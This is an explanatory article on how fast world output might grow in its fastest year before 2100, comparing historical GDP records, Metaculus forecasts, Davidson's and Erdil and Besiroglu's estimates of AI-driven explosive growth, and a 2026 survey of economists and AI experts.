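# How fast could the world economy grow in its fastest year before 2100? Forecasts, their heavy upper tail, and AI

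## Peak annual world growth and the historical record

The world economy grows by about 3% in an ordinary year. Economists measure its size by gross world product (GWP), the value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread already includes the cost of the flour in it. Peak annual growth is the largest one-year percentage rise in GWP within a stated period, after removing inflation. Researchers debate how high this century's peak will be mainly because some of them expect AI to speed up growth a great deal.

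Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described two views of future growth. The standard story, as he called it, extrapolates from the recent past. Output per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and population growth and catch-up by poorer countries add to world growth. On this view, growth stays roughly the same until 2100, perhaps slowing down, perhaps reaching 4% a year. The explosive growth story extrapolates from a much longer period, over which growth has accelerated, and has growth reaching 30% a year before 2100. Davidson put some weight on both. A forecast of peak growth that does the same, such as the one on the forecasting website Metaculus, has a modest central estimate and a very long upper tail.

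### What a world growth rate measures

Real growth is growth in quantities rather than prices. If the money value of output rises by 8% while prices rise by 5%, real growth is 1.08/1.05 − 1, or 2.9%. Growth per head is growth in output divided by population, so total growth is roughly growth per head plus population growth. The two can differ a good deal over a century in which population growth is slowing, so a forecast of one is a poor guide to the other. For instance, the Metaculus question *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (RyanBeck, 2022) asked for growth per head in particular years such as 2032 and 2052. Each answer leaves out population growth. It also describes a single year picked in advance, and the fastest year of a century will almost certainly have higher growth than a typical one.

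Each country keeps its accounts in its own currency, so calculating world output also requires choosing how to convert them. The World Bank converts every country's inflation-adjusted output into dollars at the exchange rates of one reference year. This does not adjust for differences in living costs, as Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2025) explains. The alternative is purchasing power parity (PPP), a set of conversion rates that values the same goods at the same price everywhere. A haircut in a poor country then counts for as much as a haircut in a rich one, so poor countries make up a larger share of the total.

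The choice between market exchange rates and PPP changes the measured growth rate of the world economy as well as its size. Suppose that, at market exchange rates, a rich country produces $80 and grows by 2%, while a poor one produces $20 and grows by 5%. Together they grow by 2.6%. If PPP doubles the poor country's measured output to $40, the same two economies together grow by 3.0%.

The real figures differ by about as much. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027 using PPP weights, the basis for the IMF's headline number. Its statistical table shows 2.6% for both years at market exchange rates, and puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP. The choice of weights doesn't matter for telling 3% growth from 30%, but it does for a forecast near the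 historical record, where half a percentage point can decide whether a year sets a new high.

### The record since 1961

The World Bank's annual growth series starts in 1961. Growth averaged 3.46% from then to 2024, according to Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*, with a low of −2.8% in 2020 and a high of 6.6% in 1964. Growth exceeded 6% in only three years. The totals in the table come from Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, which republishes World Bank data. The split between population and output per head comes from two series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World*.

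| Year | World growth | Growth per head | Population growth | World growth in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 6.57% | 4.4% | 2.1% | 5.02% |
| 1973 | 6.40% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 5.60% |
| 2021 | 6.35% | 5.5% | 0.8% | −2.88% |

The two older records came in the middle of a long boom. Worldometer's list covers 1962 to 2023, and growth exceeded 5% in eleven of those years, ten of them before 1977. From 1977 until the pandemic, the highest annual growth was 4.68%, in 1984.

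Growth averaged over longer periods has also slowed, although starting in a slump inflates a decade's average. MacroScan's *World Economy* avoids this problem by measuring from one cyclical peak to another. On that basis, the world economy grew by 5.4% a year from 1961 to 1973, and no later peak-to-peak period up to 2018 averaged more than 3.5%.

Slower population growth explains part of the decline. In 1964, population growth contributed a little over two percentage points of world growth. World population grew by only 0.96% in 2024. At that rate, equalling the 1964 record would require output per head to grow by about 5.6%, faster than in any year since 1961.

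Individual countries have grown much faster than the world ever has. Spain grew by 11.84% in 1961, only the eighth-fastest rate among 107 countries that year, according to World Bank data reported by StatisticsTimes (2026). The IMF expects Taiwan, which supplies hardware to the AI industry, to grow by 10.7% in 2026 (Mint, *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28*, 2026). The United States, a much larger economy already at the technological frontier, grew by 6.5% in 1966, its fastest year of the 1960s (StatisticsTimes, 2026).

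World growth is less extreme than national growth, partly because booms rarely coincide. In the year Spain grew by 11.84%, the United States grew by 2.3%. A country behind the frontier can also import machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, whereas the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy from. Double-digit national growth is therefore good evidence that factories, roads and skills can expand at that pace for a while, but much weaker evidence that they could do so across the whole world at once.

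The last row of the table is the most useful for forecasting the century's peak. The world economy grew about 6.4% in 2021, so the peak for the whole century can't be lower than that. The exact floor depends on the series. The IMF shows 6.5% for 2021 at market exchange rates, and the World Bank's figures change slightly between editions. In notes that Our World in Data's *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026) reproduces, the World Bank cautions that growth rates from editions with different base years are not comparable, because a new base year changes the countries' weights in the total. A forecast that covers only future years has no such floor, and its median could reasonably be lower.

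If growth stays between 2% and 4%, as in the standard story, the fastest year of the century has probably already happened. Only another deep slump with a quick recovery, or a real increase in how fast the economy can grow, would produce a faster one.

### Doubling times and levels

Growth rates above about 10% are hard to picture, and it helps to turn them into doubling times. An economy that grows at a constant rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size after *t* years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

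doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 3% growth, *g* is 0.03 and the doubling time is 0.693/0.0296, or about 23 years. The last column of the table below shows the size of the economy after 15 years at each rate, as a multiple of its starting size.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times |
| 7% | 10 years | 2.8 times |
| 11.3% | 6.5 years | 5.0 times |
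| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 76% | 1.2 years | about 4,800 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 32,800 times |

GWP was $118 trillion in 2025. After fifteen years, it would reach about $184 trillion if it grew 3% a year, or about $6,000 trillion if it grew 30% a year.

At the highest growth rates in the table, small disagreements about the rate imply very large disagreements about the eventual size of the economy, provided that the rate lasts. Going from 76% to 100% annual growth shortens the doubling time by less than three months, but after 15 years the faster economy is almost seven times as large as the slower one.

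### One fast year, a lasting boom and a rebound

Peak growth describes a single year, and growth that fast need not last. An economy that grows by 30% a year for fifteen years becomes 51 times as large, which would transform the world. An economy that grows by 30% in only one of those years and by 3% in the other fourteen has the same peak, but it only about doubles in size.

To guard against this, some forecasts use average growth over several years. One year of 30% growth and four of 3% give a five-year average of 7.9%, so a forecaster could consistently give a high probability to a 30% year and a low one to a five-year average of 30%. A difference between these two probabilities therefore doesn't by itself show that forecasters disagree.

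A rebound can produce a high growth rate even if output only returns to its earlier level. In Worldometer's figures, GWP fell from $85.1 trillion in 2019 to $82.7 trillion in 2020, then rose 6.35% to $87.9 trillion in 2021. Over the two years it grew by 3.3%, or about 1.6% a year, and ended roughly 2% below where it would have been had it kept growing at its 2019 rate. Macrobond's *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth* noted in the decade's fifth year that the rebound was the fastest growth since the 1970s, but that the decade was so far the weakest since 1960. Excluding 2021 and the 2010 recovery from the financial crisis, the fastest year of this century up to 2023 was 2004, at 4.47%.

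The further output falls, the higher the growth rate when it fully recovers. In the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), war cuts Kuwait's output by 16.7% in 2026. Kuwait would then need 20% growth just to return to its 2025 level. If a catastrophe destroyed 23% of world output and the economy fully recovered within a year, world growth that year would be 30%.

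Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is a rise in GWP of more than 30% in a year, which the imagined recovery from catastrophe would meet. Requiring GWP to be at least 30% above its highest level *in any earlier year* would exclude such a recovery. Measured this way, growth in 2021 was 3.3%, the margin over 2019, and growth in the imagined recovery is zero. The change makes no difference when fast growth does not follow a slump, which is the case the argument about AI concerns.

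The 30% threshold is a convention, since nothing in economics sets 30% growth apart from 25%. It is useful because it is roughly ten times the present rate and well over four times the record set in 1964, so no ordinary boom or measurement quirk in the post-war data comes near it.

### Median, quartile and tail

Nobody can confidently predict the century's peak annual growth rate as a single number, so forecasters give a distribution, which is a range of possible values with a probability attached to each part.

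The forecast can be pictured as a hundred equally likely futures, ordered from the lowest peak to the highest. In the first 25, growth never exceeds the 6.4% reached in 2021, so that remains the peak. The peak is between 6.4% and 9% in the next 25, between 9% and 25% in the 25 after that, and above 25% in the last 25. The median is 9%, meaning the peak is as likely to be above 9% as below it. The lower quartile, 6.4%, and the upper quartile, 25%, mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the futures. The upper tail is the set of very high outcomes at the far end.

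These numbers are invented, but any forecast of the century's peak will be skewed upward to some degree, even one from a forecaster who thinks explosive growth unlikely. The peak cannot be lower than the growth already recorded in 2021, which is less than three points below the median here. The peak has no comparable upper limit, and the upper quartile is sixteen points above the median.

The median also doesn't reflect how extreme the tail is. Suppose the peak in the hundredth future is 1,000% instead of 100%, so that the economy grows elevenfold in a year instead of doubling. The median and quartiles stay the same, but the mean rises by nine percentage points. Two people can therefore agree on a median of 9% and still have very different views of the century. To find out whether they do, one has to ask each of them how much probability they put on a peak above 30%.

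## Probabilities of very fast growth before 2100

Published estimates of the chance that the world economy will grow by 30% in some year this century range from under a quarter to more than half. Forecasters disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions. Only some had to assume that human-level AI arrives, and the growth thresholds and deadlines varied.

### The Metaculus forecast of the century's peak

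The most direct forecast comes from Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* (2020), a question about the fastest year of the 21st century. Forecasters submit probability distributions for the growth of total world output, and the website combines them into one community forecast.

| Date of copy | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
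| February 2025 | 46 | 7.25% | 11.5% | 76.1% |
| August 2026 | 52 | 7.21% | 11.3% | 28.9% |

The median has barely moved. It was 11.2% in another copy from 2025, when Metaculus counted 51 forecasters. But the upper quartile fell by more than 60% while the number of forecasters rose by six. When about fifty forecasts vary this widely, a few people can move the upper quartile that far.

The quartiles of the Metaculus forecast also give a rough probability that growth will peak above 30%. In February 2025 that probability was between 25% and 50%. Spreading the probability between the median and the upper quartile evenly on a logarithmic scale puts it at about 37%. By August 2026 the upper quartile had fallen to just below 30%, so the probability was slightly less than 25%, a drop that the median alone does not show.

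These forecasters put about a 75% chance on a peak above 7.2%, their lower quartile. That would be faster growth than in any year since 1961, so even some outcomes below their median would be unusual.

The February 2025 copy also gives a 5.8% probability of growth above 10,000%, the top of the question's scale. Growth of 10,000% would make the economy 101 times as large in a single year. The 5.8% is easy to misread as a growth rate because it appears in a row of them, but the figure in the same position in Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world…* (2021) is labelled "Upper bound". Three of the 46 forecasters would be enough to produce 5.8% if they were certain of such a year, so it is weak evidence that informed people take hundredfold growth seriously.

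The question closes on 30 December 2100, and Metaculus plans to settle it two days later. Metaculus cannot settle it much earlier because a later year could set a new record. A forecaster aged 30 today would be about 105 by then, so points on a website are a poor incentive, and forecasters won't be able to learn from early mistakes. The forecast is better read as a poll of about fifty interested people than as the result of a tested forecasting method.

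### Inconsistent answers to related questions

More people have answered questions about explosive growth itself. The largest group, 174 forecasters in October 2025, answered Matthew_Barnett's Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow…* (2020). They gave a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the fifteen years after human-level AI. In autumn 2024, when the question had 165 forecasters, the median answer was 57% and the mean 51.7%, so some forecasters must have given probabilities far below the median. These forecasts assume that human-level AI is developed and don't measure how likely that is.

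Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130% of…* (2020) has no such condition, and rebounds do not count. In autumn 2025 its 114 forecasters had a median date of January 2055 for the first year of explosive growth, and the middle half of the distribution ran from December 2035 to 2123. This puts the chance of explosive growth before 2100 between 50% and 75%, or at about two-thirds if the probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile.

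This contradicts the forecast of peak growth. If output in one year exceeds every earlier level by 30%, it has grown by at least 30% that year, so such a year cannot be more likely than a year of at least 30% growth. Yet one group of forecasters gave it a more than 50% chance of happening before 2100, while the other group, whose median forecast of peak growth was 11.2% in 2025, gave any higher peak a less than 50% chance.

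Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will not…* (2024) covers the same event with a nearer deadline. Caplan, an economist, bet that explosive growth would not happen before 2043. In autumn 2025, 43 forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning, which implies a 15% chance of explosive growth before 2043. The larger group had already given it a 25% chance of happening by December 2035.

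Different people answer each question, and their answers don't have to be consistent with each other. The 2043 question probably gives people a better reason to be careful, since most of them can expect to see the result. But 43 forecasters are too few to settle which group is right.

Forecasters also differ over whether growth could end up between today's rate and an explosion. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) concerns a much milder but sustained acceleration. In June 2025 its 36 forecasters had a median of December 2052 and a middle half from December 2037 to 2123, almost the same dates as for the first explosive year. They gave a 20.2% probability to a date after 2170. Together, the two sets of dates suggest that growth will either stay roughly as it is or accelerate enormously. But the peak-growth forecast of August 2026 has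 half of its probability between 7.2% and 28.9%, where this pattern would leave almost none.

A doubling of output within four years requires average growth of 18.9% a year, so one exceptional year would rarely be enough. WilliamKiely (2020) asked, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* In October 2025, 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. Ten months earlier, the Metaculus forecast was 34.4%, with 91 forecasters, and the middle half of their answers ran from 5% to 50%. On a related question, 222 forecasters gave a 57% chance that a complete four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. Many of them evidently thought that growth could reach 100% a year without several years of slower but still rapid growth first.

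Most of these forecasters link very fast growth closely to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of intellectual work. In January 2025, 63 of them expected output to reach a level 25% higher than in any earlier year about four years after AGI. The middle half of that forecast ran from 1.9 years before AGI to 14.8 years after it, and Metaculus gave a 5.7% chance of a gap longer than fifty years. By autumn the median gap had shrunk to 3.4 years. Someone who accepts these forecasts should put the chance that AGI would bring explosive growth above 58%, although the lower threshold of 25% explains part of the difference.

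Forecasters expect energy use to lag behind output. In autumn 2025, their median forecast for when world energy consumption would first exceed that of every earlier year by 30% was August 2073, more than eighteen years after the corresponding date for output. Only 40 people had answered, but the gap could mean that forecasters expect very fast growth more in services and software than in steel and concrete.

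Manifold, a website where people bet play money, has similar questions, but its answers are even less stable and too erratic to count as evidence about the world economy. In a copy from July 2025, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* stood at 45%, three times the chance on Metaculus for the same event. A market on growth above 21% this century stood at 28% on 13 September 2025 and at 58% three days later. A third market, on a year of growth above 10,000% before 2100, stood at 35% and had only 14 traders.

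### How Davidson reached 10% and 30%

Davidson estimated the probability of explosive growth this century in steps, so readers can see which step they disagree with. In his main text, he multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI then causes explosive growth, which gives a probability of more than 10%. His best guess for the probability of explosive growth, in an appendix, is about 30%.

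| Step in the best guess | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that can do any job a person could do remotely arrives by 2080 | 45% |
| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unanticipated bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| Explosive growth, given such AI (80% × 75%) | 60% |
| Explosive growth by way of such AI (45% × 60%) | 27% |
| Explosive growth without such AI (2% of the remaining 55%) | 1% |
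| Total, which Davidson rounds to 30% | 28% |

The 45% is a weighted average of estimates from three sources. Davidson gave 70% of the weight to a framework by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when the computing power needed for such AI would become affordable. Her best guess was about 70% by 2080, but he used 50%, mainly because he doubted the routes that would require the least computing power. He gave 15% of the weight each to a survey of AI researchers and his own study of comparable past technological developments. He read the survey as implying 45%; the researchers' answers had averaged either 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was asked. His own study gave 15%.

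He set the deadline at 2080 because, in the growth models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after machines could replace workers. He thought this deadline was cautious and expected the acceleration to take years rather than decades.

The 80% began as the weight he gave to theories in which research is the main source of growth, since those theories predict explosive growth once AI can do the research. He raised it to 90% because several other kinds of growth model also predict this, then cut it back to 80% because the models might fail in an economy where capital can replace all human labour. He had much less evidence for the 75%, since by his own account he had done very little research on bottlenecks. If he had estimated the conditional probability directly instead of in two steps, he would have said 75% rather than 60%.

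Davidson wrote that on another day his overall probability might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. His 30% estimate is the probability that output *per head* will grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100, which would make people about fourteen times as rich on average. His probability of a single year of 30% growth in total output should therefore be at least as high, barring a sharp fall in population.

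He also thought a slowdown more likely than an explosion. He gave about 40% to growth per head falling to the bottom of its recent range or below it, under 1.5% a year. Without advanced AI, that probability rose to 65%, chiefly because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. He gave another 25% to growth continuing at between 1.5% and 5%, and only 8% to a sustained rate between 5% and 30%. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

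Davidson and Metaculus give broadly similar probabilities of explosive growth, about 30% for Davidson and between a quarter and a half for Metaculus in early 2025, but their median forecasts differ. Davidson's median future is an ordinary one, in which the century's fastest year may well have been 2021. The Metaculus median is a peak growth rate of 11%.

### Updating the chance that the AI arrives

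Expectations about AI have changed since 2021. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of an expert panel from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Replacing Davidson's 45% with 80% and keeping his 60% for the second factor raises the product from 27% to 48%. The product would be 27% with his more cautious second factor of one third, and 60% with the 75% he would have chosen directly.

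The two definitions of the AI are fairly similar. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Davidson's has to do any task that a top-quality worker could do remotely. The deadlines differ more, with the panel's at 2100 and Davidson's at 2080. The panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. That suggests a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, with the figure for 2080 between them. The updated product then lies between 24% and 48%, and is nearer the top if growth accelerates within a few years of AGI, as Davidson expected.

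None of this changes the estimate of the second factor, because the panel's answer is about what AI will be able to do. A person can be sure that AGI is coming and still doubt that it would make the world economy grow by 30% a year.

### An older survey that left little room for an explosion

For the standard story, Davidson relied on a survey of experts that Christensen published in 2018. The experts estimated average growth in output per head up to 2100. Their combined forecast had a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, and no expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. Davidson pointed out that a normal distribution, which fitted their answers well, would give explosive growth far less than a 1% chance.

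That is strong evidence of what the experts thought about average growth, but an expert could have expected one explosive year and still given an unremarkable average. If growth per head is 2% in seventy-nine years and 30% in one, it averages 2.3% over the eighty. Even a full decade at 30% raises the average only to 5.1%, still inside the 6% limit.

Davidson doubted that any of them expected it, but he listed reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. The organisers showed the experts growth data for 1900 to 2000 but not for the much longer period over which growth had accelerated. They did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. On average the experts rated their expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.

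### What Erdil and Besiroglu meant by "about even"

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and were somewhat more confident than Davidson. Their threshold also excludes rebounds.

Their paper gives two versions of the estimate. In the introduction, they put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by the end of the century at about even. This probability is unconditional, so it also accounts for whether automation happens. In the discussion, they call explosive growth about as likely as not *given* AGI this century, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. In a footnote, they say they argue only for the conditional estimate, though they also find the unconditional one plausible.

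Both can be true, but only if AGI is very likely. A conditional probability of 60% and an 80% chance of AGI give an unconditional probability of 48%, or about even. If the conditional probability is 40%, the unconditional probability is at most 40%, even if AGI is certain. Their arguments support the conditional figure, so that is the one to quote.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI. This is a mistake, because the 30% already allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. His conditional probability is 60%. A reader who took the 30% as conditional and multiplied it by the 45% chance he gave to such AI being developed would get 13.5%, less than half his actual estimate.

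They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, using verbal ratings that their scale converts into probability ranges.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs cannot expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to steer for firms to rely on it | 10–33% |
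| GDP statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit production | 1–10% |

Most of these ranges rest on judgement, but Erdil and Besiroglu started from a calculation for scarce inputs. Growth rates have risen roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this short record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rates rise another tenfold. They lowered this to below 33% because of how much land and energy remain unused, and because a rapid build-up of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if the objection were correct.

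The nine ranges do not clearly imply even odds. If the objections were independent, multiplying the chances that each one fails would give the chance that none holds. That chance would be 24% using the midpoints of the ranges, 57% using the lowest values and 9% using the highest.

Erdil and Besiroglu reject the assumption that the objections are independent, and their conclusion depends heavily on this. If AI is very good at solving problems, it should help to overcome several bottlenecks at once, so if one objection fails, the others probably fail too. Several objections also depend on the same quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. In the extreme case, the weaker objections hold only if the strongest one does, and the chance that none holds is the chance that the strongest one fails, which is between 67% and 90%. Even odds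 lie between this extreme and the 24% implied by independence. A sceptic who thinks the objections are less closely related could accept every range in the table and still put the chance of explosive growth well below 50%.

Estimates of the conditional probability are close together, at 60% from Davidson, 58% from Metaculus and 33% to 66% from Erdil and Besiroglu, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu built on Davidson's report, thanked him for comments and had financial support from Open Philanthropy, which had published the report. Their estimate and Davidson's also depend heavily on the same family of growth models, so a flaw in those models would affect both.

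### The estimates side by side

The table refers to total world output unless it states otherwise. The ranges for peak growth follow from the quartiles of the Metaculus forecast.

| Source | Date | Threshold | Window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, peak growth | February 2025 | One year above 30% | 2001–2100 | 25–50% |
| Metaculus, peak growth | February 2025 | One year above 10,000% | 2001–2100 | 5.8% |
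| Metaculus, peak growth | August 2026 | One year above 30% | 2001–2100 | Just under 25% |
| Metaculus, first explosive year | Autumn 2025 | 30% above earlier peak | By January 2055 | 50% |
| Metaculus, Caplan's bet | Autumn 2025 | 30% above earlier peak | Before 2043 | 15% |
| WilliamKiely | October 2025 | Output doubles in four years | Before 2050 | 43% |
| Metaculus, ten-year average | June 2025 | Average above 6% a year | By December 2052 | 50% |
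| Metaculus, growth after AI | October 2025 | One year of at least 30% | 15 years after human-level AI | 58%, given such AI |
| Davidson, floor | 2021 | Annual growth above 30% | By 2100 | More than 10% |
| Davidson, best guess | 2021 | Growth per head above 30% for over ten years | Starting before 2100 | About 30% |
| Davidson, conditional | 2021 | Growth per head above 30% for over ten years | Starting before 2100 | About 60%, given advanced AI by 2080 |
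| Davidson, with the 2026 panel's chance of AGI | 2021 and 2026 | Growth per head above 30% for over ten years | Starting before 2100 | 24–48% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, introduction | 2023 | 30% above earlier peak, after widespread automation | By 2100 | About even |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, discussion | 2023 | 30% above earlier peak | This century | 33–66%, given AGI this century |

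## Surveys, wagers and interest rates over shorter horizons

Evidence about nearer dates is easier to check than forecasts of the century's peak. Economists and AI experts have been surveyed on US growth up to 2050, five people have bet on US growth up to 2033, and the prices of long-term bonds depend partly on how fast investors expect to get richer. The survey forecasts are for much slower growth than those on Metaculus. The bet and the bond prices are harder to interpret.

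### Forecasts of US growth to 2050

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at think tanks. The superforecasters had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

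The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than a typical entry on a forecasting website. But only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group reserved for well-known names such as Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited.

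Everyone considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes good literature reviews and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
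- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, runs companies as well as a very good chief executive, and controls robots that can fix the plumbing in any home.

The scenarios counted an ability only if AI could match a human professional's cost and reliability. The descriptions did not cover adoption, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use the available AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The other groups' averages for the rapid scenario ranged from 12.6% to 18.1%.

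The respondents then forecast average annual growth in total US output for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The median economist expected 2.5% in both periods, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. For 2045–2049, the economists' median was 2.0% under slow progress, 2.8% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. The table compares the groups' forecasts for that period, and its last two columns come from combined distributions.

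| Group | Median, all scenarios | Median, rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress | Chance of growth above 10%, all scenarios | Chance of growth above 10%, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

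Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States today, but the country averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973, when its population was growing faster. Under the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, the economy in 2050 would be about a quarter larger than under their unconditional forecasts. Even the AI experts' 5.3%, which would double output in about thirteen years, is far below the 30% that Davidson considered.

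The economists therefore expected machines that outperform most workers to add about one percentage point to growth. Many cited slow adoption and other obstacles. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently next to each question.

Greater optimism about AI doesn't seem to change the growth forecasts much. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its regular expert panel, which later gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. But the panel's economists expected growth of only 4.0% in 2045–2049 in that scenario, and its AI experts expected 6.0%.

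The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, describes the reasons given by the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030. Some expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh any political or demographic drag. Others doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, partly because it might not count an economy that had expanded into space.

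### What the survey can reveal about growth above 10%

The economists' range of 1.0% to 7.0% describes a typical economist's uncertainty. Its ends are the median of their 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, so unusual answers have little effect. Suppose nine out of ten economists are certain that growth will be below 5%, and the other is certain that it will be 12%. The median 90th percentile is then below 5%, even though one economist in ten expects 12%.

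To preserve such disagreement, Karger and colleagues also fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. This pooled distribution is wider. In economists' forecasts for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, its 90th percentile is 8.43%, compared with 7.0% by the other method.

The researchers capped growth at 10% to limit the influence of extreme forecasts, and their chart shows only the total probability above that level. The last two columns of the table give these totals. Average growth of 11% counts the same as average growth of 100%, so the chart doesn't show how far the upper tail extends.

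Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of 10% or higher for growth in 2045–2049, which no large rich country has ever sustained, even though the group's median was 5.3%. A quarter of the AI experts gave a 90th percentile of 15.9% or higher, and a quarter of the economists gave one of at least 10%.

These answers also suggest that the chart understates the tail. A quarter of the AI experts gave growth of 10% or more at least an even chance. If all answers were weighted equally, that quarter alone would bring the group's average probability to at least 12.5%, but the chart shows 10.4%. The cap and the weighting of the answers may explain the difference. The paper's text also puts the AI experts' 90th percentile at the 10% cap for 2025–2029, but the chart shows only 3.5% of their probability above 10% in that period, even under rapid progress. The chart's totals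 are therefore best treated as approximate.

The shape of the fitted distributions matters even more for explosive growth. The researchers used normal distributions (bell curves), whose tails shrink very quickly. If an economist gives a median of 3.5% and a 90th percentile of 7.0%, the normal distribution that fits these two numbers has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. Growth of 30% is then almost ten standard deviations above the median and has practically no chance under that distribution.

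The survey asked only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so an economist who gave growth of 30% a 5% chance could have given the same three numbers as one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance. The survey is good evidence that most economists don't expect explosive growth, even with very capable AI, but it can't show how unlikely they think it is.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about growth

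Public statements about AI's economic effects vary more than the survey medians. Some of the most dramatic come from people who run AI companies. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The economists in the survey expected 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly.

Published estimates of growth are just as far apart. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year with AGI.

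Acemoglu and Korinek were describing different technologies. Acemoglu considered the tasks that AI was likely to take over soon, while Korinek assumed machines that outperform most workers. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that most of the disagreement among forecasters is about how capable AI will become, and that they mostly agree about the economics.

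The survey was designed to test this by asking for growth forecasts under a given level of AI progress. The researchers split the variance of the pooled forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–2049, the shares were as follows.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the AI scenario | 75.3% |
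| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the AI scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which AI scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which AI scenario will happen | 0.3% |

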